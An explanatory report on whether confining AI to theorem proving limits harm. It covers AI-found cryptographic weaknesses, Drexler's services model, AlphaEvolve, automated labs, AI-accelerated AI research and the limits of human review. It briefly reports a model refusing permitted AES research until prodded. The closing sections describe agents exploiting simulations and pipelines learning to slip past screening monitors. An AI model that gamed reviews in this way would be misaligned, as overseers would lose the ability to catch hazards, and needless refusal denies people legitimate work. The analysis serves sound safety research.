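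Researchers still debate whether AI mainly helps novices or people who are already skilled. The answer affects how long the need for hands-on skill will limit who can cause great harm. If AI mainly helps experts, the number of people able to cause such harm may grow slowly, though each could work faster. If it can guide novices through whole procedures, the number could grow quickly. Automated laboratories might weaken the barrier for both groups by replacing some of the manual work.

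### Where the path is short

The table compares what remains to be done in different fields once a theoretical result is available.

| Field | What still has to happen |
|---|---|
| Breaking encryption with ordinary computers | Somebody runs the program on a computer fast enough for it |
| Software and AI methods | Somebody writes and tests the code; training a large model also takes many specialised chips |
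| Drug and protein design | Laboratories make and test the candidates, and medicines need clinical trials |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Somebody obtains the materials, makes the agent and delivers it without being stopped |
| Nuclear weapons | A state, in practice, builds an industry to produce the material |
| Mathematics with no known application | Somebody finds a use, which may take a few years or a few centuries |

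The path from theorem to technology is shortest in cryptography and software, where the result can be nearly the whole product. A fast new algorithm can reach millions of computers through an ordinary update, with nothing to manufacture. Cryptography is the more dangerous of the two because an attacker can exploit a weakness at once, while defenders may need years to replace the systems that contain it. A cryptographic result can still be harmless if the method is too slow, so its running time deserves as much attention as its proof.

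Proposals to confine AI to mathematics have an awkward weakness, because a proof-only system's most natural products are algorithms, which need the least additional work before somebody can use them. The proposals would offer more protection in chemistry and biology, because the system would know neither field and the physical barriers in both would further protect people from its results.

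## What happened when AI mathematics reached cryptography?

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found a serious weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the government was urging the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace that cryptography. These events are the clearest evidence so far that AI mathematics can have consequences outside mathematics.

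### Why a better algorithm is an attack

RSA can sign messages as well as encrypt them. The toy key described earlier has public number 33, public exponent 3 and secret exponent 7. Its owner can sign the number 4 by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and publishing the remainder, 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the 3rd power, divide by 33 and get back 4, which shows that the signer knew the secret exponent. Web browsers use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Somebody who could factor real RSA keys could therefore impersonate a bank or a software company as well as read its messages.

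Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, relies on a different problem. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A computer can quickly add a point to itself k times, even when k has more than 70 digits, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find k from the starting point and the result.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof that factoring has no polynomial-time method would also prove that P and NP are different, which is an open question. People trust these systems because mathematicians have spent decades looking for fast methods without finding any. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that these assumptions are shaky and that AI might break them.

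Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. When somebody finds a faster attack, that number falls for every key of the same type, even though the keys and software haven't changed. A programming error is easier to deal with because an update can usually fix it. If the underlying mathematics is weak, even correct code is insecure, and both ends of every connection have to switch to another system.

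The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for computers that already share a key, scrambles data in repeated rounds and doesn't depend on a single neat problem like factoring. Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Minicrypt to an imaginary world where ciphers like AES can be secure but public-key encryption is impossible. People there could still sign messages, but two strangers couldn't agree on a secret key over the internet. An AI that broke every form of public-key encryption would leave us in roughly that world.

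### The attack on HAWK

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing replacements based on other problems, known as post-quantum cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for an additional signature standard. Its designers included Leo Ducas of Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

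HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to match a lattice with a rotated copy of itself. An automorphism is a way of moving a lattice so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square grid does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of automorphism could attack such a system, but they had not determined whether HAWK's lattice made this possible.

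Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model, found a cryptographic weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together in a sandbox isolated from other computers, with mathematical software and published research. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. The process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

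For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which is why Anthropic describes its key strength as effectively halved. Longer keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

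Mythos also improved attacks on several shared-key ciphers. These attacks work only on weakened versions with fewer rounds, which cryptographers study to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | About 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker | 200 to 800 times faster, but still completely impractical |
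| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Fewer than 2³⁰ messages, and under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical, according to Anthropic, which gave no figures |

The AES work needed less technical help than the HAWK attack but more encouragement. Mythos at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it models tend to give up on this problem too early, and later sent a few short messages insisting on an original result. Mythos found the main idea three days later. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking the attack, because nobody can run it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it on a real key.

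Anthropic points out that NIST's review is meant to find flaws before anyone relies on a system. Researchers had already broken another post-quantum candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. HAWK's designers lost a promising candidate, but the attack put no one's data at risk because nobody was using the scheme. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system that people were using, a problem its own researchers and OpenAI's faced within months.

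### The lattice papers

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The papers matter more than the HAWK result because NIST has already adopted two lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

Many lattice systems rely on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The exact value of 5x + 8y is 4, but the public key gives it as 5. If the values were exact, anyone could solve two equations for x and y by ordinary algebra. With hundreds of unknowns and a small error in every equation, the errors grow during the algebra until they hide the answer.

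ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep keys short by using equations that follow an algebraic pattern, so that one line of numbers can stand for many equations. Lattices with this kind of pattern are called structured. Attackers can exploit the pattern, and Claude's attack does so with a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, n^(log₂ n) grows from 2¹⁰⁰ to only 2¹²¹, while 2ⁿ grows from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. Longer keys therefore add much less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack than against an exponential one.

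This has little bearing on keys of the present size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far out of reach. The panel calls this amount of computation "galactic", the word Recht used for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist. NIST wrote on December 3, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026) agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits.

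CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether better versions will threaten real keys. It advises organisations to use the highest security level they can and to design systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. But it advises against delaying the switch to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

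The supporting papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which lack the exploitable pattern but are less efficient. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), Lean had checked the proofs, with the same outcome for the attack as for the results that help defenders.

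### What companies and governments have confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile found other weaknesses, which they have not published. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and sets rules for protecting its secrets, made the first official statement on December 2. It said that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency advised the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that day.

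Other official statements were calmer. On the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office jointly denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The NSA had briefed Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who also saw no immediate threat. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

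On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. US and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as a general goal, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

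The companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither they nor the government has said whether the findings break any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it. The official advice suggests the problem lies in older public-key systems, because post-quantum methods mainly replace those. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". But the Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, the common version with 2,048-bit keys, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Both could be right if the findings weaken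 RSA without making an attack practical, or if they mainly concern elliptic curves.

Even a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is a reason to hurry. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to read later. Signatures are different, because a future forger can exploit an old signature system only while people still accept it.

The discoveries had already affected things far outside mathematics, though the public didn't know what they were. Companies brought forward expensive upgrades, and the price of bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply amid warnings and rumours.

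### What anonymous sources have reported

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The reports of this request come from unnamed sources, and Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

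A Reuters report of December 6, which appears as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds details from two anonymous sources. They said that Google had paused as well, in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research
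- limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a first look for the agency at any important code-breaking result

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the government required clearances, they would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s.

On the same day, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios on private talks under way since the summer. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei named no sources for this, and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

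"Enough computing power" could mean enough to run an attack the companies already have, or enough to search for a better one, in a search like the one OpenAI ran on Navier–Stokes with about 10,000 agents. In the first case, the main protection is how much computing power the attack takes, and that protection will weaken as computers improve. In the second, a company could keep the danger from growing by not starting the search, so a request to pause would make more sense. It isn't clear from the Axios report which was meant.

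The extent of any pause is also uncertain. Anthropic published its lattice papers in November, after its work had reportedly stopped, although the research may have been finished earlier. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and defends testing models' cryptographic abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming government involvement on the record. He said on a podcast that encryption was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results, but he did not confirm that the NSA had asked OpenAI to stop.

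### Should the research slow down?

MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts that some results should stay secret for a while. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when defenders need time to prepare. But Goldwasser distinguishes being careful about publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself, which she opposes.

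Goldwasser first argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy through attempts to break it. AI can make those attempts more thorough, help designers choose safer key sizes, and perhaps show the least that any attack would require. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in one place wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography. That interest doesn't obviously favour either side, since a new attack could also hurt a company like hers.

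The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the second argument more bluntly, telling Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But a Chinese company with equally good models wouldn't necessarily find the same weakness at once, because it would still have to choose the right problem, pay for the search and have some luck.

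The case for restriction starts with the fact that defenders need years to replace old cryptography. Until they finish, any attack a company finds is worth stealing. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal one, and notes that the AI companies are responsible for their own security. A pause would leave less to steal, whereas a company that has already found an attack must keep it secret until the upgrade is complete.

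A pause also hurts defenders, because they may not replace a system until they know it is weak. Without the companies' discoveries, the NSA would have had less reason to issue its warning in December. But every other laboratory also learned from that warning that there was something to find in the cryptography people use now. The companies may be withholding their discovery dates to limit such clues, since others could use the dates to judge how hard the search was.

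On the public evidence, Goldwasser's position is stronger if other countries are close behind, and the case for a pause is stronger if they are most likely to catch up through theft. Outsiders can't judge either possibility well while the details remain secret.

### Would a narrow system have been safer?

None of these results is known to have come from a narrow system. Mythos is a general-purpose model that also finds and exploits bugs in software, and the companies have not described the unreleased models behind the December disclosures. But the same attack would be just as dangerous if it came from a system that only proves theorems.

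HAWK shows how that could happen. Its specification is public, and earlier researchers had already identified the relevant question. A user could ask the proof-only system for a program that computes a suitable automorphism from any HAWK key within a certain number of steps, and a proof that it works. The system wouldn't need any information about signatures or their use. It wouldn't need a network connection either, and the agents that found the real attack also worked in a sandbox. The sandbox protected other computers from the agents, but it couldn't make the result harmless once Anthropic's researchers had read it.

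A narrow system would still have made some of this work harder. Mythos began with a long review of published research and ran experiments as it worked. In the AES project, it also came up with the approach after a researcher had asked for little more than an original result. A user of the proof-only system would have to know what to ask and how to state it formally, which would stop many amateurs but probably not an intelligence agency. Requiring a proof would also exclude some useful attacks. For example, the best public method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers works well in practice, but nobody has fully proved how fast it is.

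Confining the system would limit its benefits in the same way. A prover that can find a flaw in HAWK before anyone uses it can help designers avoid the next flaw. It can also prove results that support other systems. Whether a discovery mainly helps attackers or defenders depends on who learns of it first and how quickly people can replace what it breaks.

Anthropic and OpenAI also found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries don't depend on one company's model or one team's luck. If so, a developer that confined its AI to safer branches of mathematics would avoid finding attacks itself but do little to stop others from finding them. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, so their results don't prove that any capable laboratory would make a particular discovery.

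## What changes when results flow into engineering automatically?

Anthropic's researchers tested the attack on HAWK themselves before announcing it, and HAWK's designers then chose to withdraw the scheme. People had time to think at each stage. An automated research pipeline removes some of those stages, because software passes a result straight to the next program or machine.

### How separate parts can form an agent

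Imagine a laboratory looking for a better catalyst. A generator proposes recipes, but it has no equipment and no record of earlier experiments. A planner uses the measurements so far to pick the next recipe to test, but it can't mix anything. A robot mixes any recipe it receives and measures the reaction. Suppose the first recipe scores 40 and one with more nickel scores 55. The planner then picks a recipe with still more nickel, the score drops to 52, and the planner tries a higher temperature instead.

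This laboratory as a whole is an agent, because it chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what it observes. No single component could improve a catalyst alone, since most of the laboratory's intelligence is in the generator, its goal is in the planner's scoring rule, and its affordances are in the robot.

The proof-only system could serve as the generator in a loop like this. Whenever the planner needed an algorithm, other software could write a formal specification, submit it to the prover and run the program it returned. The prover would stay as narrow as before, but its restrictions would not apply to the rest of the loop.

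The danger of such a loop depends on its goal and its reach. The catalyst laboratory can affect only the chemicals on its shelves. A loop with access to a company's bank account and a standing instruction to raise profits could affect much more.

### Drexler's services and Ngo's objections

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI by linking specialised services, without building a single general agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited resources. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could, including developing new services.

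Drexler disputes the common assumption that a group of very capable AI systems would behave like one large agent. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several systems into one set. A user can ask one service for a plan and a competing service for criticism of it. Services also need not conspire. For example, a fixed function, which always turns the same input into the same output, can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes.

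He also argues that people can control linked services without understanding how each one works inside, by controlling what passes between the services. A component can't pass on information it never received. Overseers can also watch which services a task uses. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help with making neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

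Drexler regards narrow expertise in theorem proving as less worrying than skill at acting in the physical world or influencing people. But he doesn't claim his model guarantees safety. People could use the services to do harm or to build a dangerous agent, and linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thinks this last possibility needs more study.

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his criticism, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations, essays and background knowledge, and he couldn't see how several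 services would share that work. Humans also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so developers may find it more efficient to build those abilities once, in one system.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from planning and execution. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The remaining AI services could merge into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

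An overseer also has to decide which services to use and in what order. To do this for any task, it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans over long periods. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, which would return them to their disagreement about how well complex work can be divided.

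Events have so far supported Ngo on that point, at least in mathematics. The teams behind the Navier–Stokes and Fermat proofs consisted of many copies of one general-purpose model, not different specialists. The Navier–Stokes agents also sent each other millions of messages, so Drexler's argument that fixed functions can't negotiate doesn't apply to them. According to a forum summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a single general agent is also likely to outperform linked services at most tasks once somebody can build one, although people could then use the services to keep the agent under control.

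### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is closer to what Drexler described, because each part has a definite job and people can inspect what passes between them. It improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then runs without human help:

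1. The software picks an earlier program to improve, along with others that may provide ideas.
2. It combines these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes replacements for particular lines of code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones.
4. The software makes the changes and runs the new program on increasingly difficult tests, dropping it if it does badly on the early ones.
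5. It stores promising programs with their scores and starts again.

For example, if the user wants the largest possible network with some property, the evaluation function runs each program, checks that the network it builds has the property, and returns the network's size. Bad suggestions from Gemini don't spoil the search because they score badly. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

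The same loop can do engineering if the user supplies a different program and evaluation function. AlphaEvolve can therefore move from mathematics to data centres without new training.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by the system recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. According to VentureBeat, the rule reduces the processing power left unused when some machines run out of memory. The system also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made one operation 23% faster and shortened training overall by 1%. Those figures imply that the operation took only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

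People still choose what to improve before the loop runs, and engineers decide afterward whether to use the final program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months refining the goals and constraints they gave it, because they often discovered what was missing only after seeing results. Engineers could read and debug the scheduling rule because it was short, ordinary code. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, the change had to pass formal checks, and the chip's designers confirmed that it was correct.

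A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. In two days, the system found better rules for managing temporary storage, work that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. A team can easily check one surprising circuit by hand, but if it receives such proposals every day, it will be tempted to leave more of the checking to software.

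### AI co-scientists and automated laboratories

AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can score the answers, which rules out anything that needs experiments by hand. AI co-scientists help at an earlier stage, when researchers are still deciding what to test. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose biomedical hypotheses, debate them, rank them and refine the best. Jedlička groups it with Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, as a system that keeps human experts in charge. But he observes that with the most autonomous systems, the scientist may do little more than set the aim, write the prompt and supervise.

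In research that needs only a computer, software can already go from idea to finished paper. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana, comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, drafts a paper and puts it through simulated peer review. A person still has to decide whether to believe the paper and whether to act on it.

Linking a model to other software can also make it more capable in dangerous subjects. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) found that a biomedical model working alone answered 74.6% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biology and chemistry, and 78.5% as part of an agent with a search tool.

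Automated laboratories add physical experiments. King calls a laboratory "self-driving" only if software selects the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine what the software selects next. His robot Adam, which studied yeast genetics in the 2000s, assigned probabilities to competing hypotheses and chose experiments that would help distinguish them. In an example with invented figures, Adam starts with a 50% probability that gene A makes a certain enzyme and a 50% probability that gene B does. It then tries to grow yeast without gene A, which should fail to grow 90% of the time if A makes the enzyme and 10% of the time if B does. If the yeast fails to grow, the probability for A rises to 90%, and Adam can move on to another question.

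Language models have made such laboratories much more flexible. ChemAgents, the robotic chemist, can read papers, whereas Adam formed its hypotheses from knowledge of biology encoded in logic. In a self-driving laboratory, people still choose the field of study and stock the chemicals, but within those limits the software decides what to mix. King warns that such systems could automate mistakes and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

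For now, the cost of experiments slows these pipelines. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as AI makes new hypotheses almost free, the cost of testing them will limit research. They cite an estimate that bringing one new drug to market costs $2.6 billion. Simulations can weed out weak ideas cheaply, but agents are particularly good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score highly without achieving the real aim.

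This bottleneck also provides some safety, because somebody usually has to approve an expensive experiment. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be fastest in fields where a computer can check the results. In those fields, people have the least financial reason to stop and review the work.

### Feedback into AI development

AI development is one of those fields. A new training method is code, and another program can test it, although large tests need many expensive chips. A narrow system can therefore help build general ones faster. AlphaEvolve has already done this on a small scale by shortening the training of the Gemini models it relies on.

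Drexler expected AI to improve AI in this way without any system modifying itself. One tool might find a better training method, another might prepare the data, and developers would use both to build the next tools. People would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on November 30, 2026, describes companies that have made part of this shift. AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

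The cumulative effect depends heavily on the size of each improvement. If every generation of AI made the next one 1% cheaper to train, ten generations would cut the cost by less than 10%. If every generation halved the cost, ten would make training about 1,000 times cheaper.

The latest measurement suggests that AI's total effect on AI research is already large. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The baseline period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without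 that help would have been about 1.2 times the baseline.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

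The evidence that AI can do the whole job is weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human technique. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, even after they ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

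These findings are compatible because an agent that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's pace while people still provide most of the best ideas. What happens next depends partly on whether the acceleration compounds. If research speed takes a year to double, and each later doubling needs the same amount of research as the first, the second doubling would take six months and the third three months. In theory, the speed would become infinite within two years. Real research would run into limits first, such as the supply of chips, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

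METR studied a company that uses general-purpose models, so its estimate doesn't show what a narrow system could contribute. AlphaEvolve's 1% speedup of AI training is a more direct example of what an algorithm-finding loop can do, but AlphaEvolve also depends on a general-purpose model, Gemini, for its ideas. A prover that found a much better training algorithm could have a far larger effect, though no published case comes close. The danger that the proof-only system would speed up AI training is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

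### How many hazards would reviewers miss?

People could try to catch dangerous results by reviewing them before anyone uses them. This gets harder as the number of results grows, as the following calculation illustrates with invented figures.

Suppose a field produces N results a year, a share h of them are hazardous, people review a share r, and a reviewer recognises a hazard with probability d. If they choose results to review at random, the expected number of missed hazards is

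N × h × (1 − r × d).

Suppose 0.1% of 10,000 results are hazardous, which makes ten hazards. If people review every result and recognise 90% of the hazards, they miss one. Now suppose automation raises the output to 1,000,000 results, including 1,000 hazards, and people can review only 5%. They review five times as many results as before, but they see only 50 of the hazards, recognise 45 and miss 955.

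Hiring more reviewers would help, but at an hour per result, reviewing everything would take more than 500 full-time staff. An hour may be far too little, since two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to check one attack on a weakened version of AES.

The same reviewers can catch more hazards by focusing on riskier fields. Suppose these fields, such as cryptography, produce 10% of the results but 80% of the hazards. If reviewers work only on those fields, they can check half of the results there and catch 360 hazards.

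Automated screening could help more. Suppose a program checks every result and flags 95% of the hazards and 2% of the harmless results. People could review all of the roughly 20,900 flagged results, and would catch 855 hazards. But if the program flagged 10% of the harmless results, there would be about 100,900 flagged results, and reviewers would have time for only half.

| Results a year | What people review | Human reviews | Hazards missed |
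|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Everything | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | A random 5% | 50,000 | 955 |
| 1,000,000 | Half the results in riskier fields | 50,000 | 640 |
| 1,000,000 | All flagged results, with 2% false alarms | 20,930 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | As many flagged results as possible, with 10% false alarms | 50,000 | 576 |
| 1,000,000 | Everything | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Combining the two methods would reduce the number of hazards missed with the less accurate screening program from 576 to about 241. Reviewers would begin with flagged results from the riskier fields, then spend their remaining time on other flagged results. False alarms matter almost as much as detection because they use up the reviewers' time.

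The calculation treats every hazard as equally serious, although one practical attack on RSA would matter more than hundreds of minor weaknesses. It also assumes that people can judge each result separately. Two results that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, such as a fast algorithm that works only on an unusual kind of key and a method for turning ordinary keys into that kind. Drexler's suggestion of watching which services a pipeline uses might catch some of these combinations.

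Screening could also become less effective over time. If a pipeline's score depends partly on getting results past the screening program, it may learn what the program fails to catch, just as agents learn to exploit simulations.

Finally, a review prevents harm only if the pipeline waits for it. If the next program uses each result within an hour and a review takes a week, the pipeline could be 168 steps further on by the time anyone reports a problem. Making the pipeline wait would remove much of the speed that people built it for.

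## What could contain the effects, and at what cost?

Making a pipeline wait for review limits what its results can do but doesn't change the AI system. Other measures keep the system narrow without limiting what its results can do, so developers and governments need to know whether a measure restricts the system or the effects of its results.

### Leaving data out of training

The most direct way to keep a system narrow is to leave unwanted subjects out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter used a list of suspicious terms to remove about 8% of the training documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the excluded biology and no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried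 to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with such a tool.

Excluding data from biological models has proved less durable. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to three billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The filtered models' predictions for viral proteins improved with model size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, compared with 99% as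 much for other proteins. The filter's effect was therefore selective and grew with model size. But training the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its performance for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, so 10,000 steps is a smaller obstacle than it may seem.

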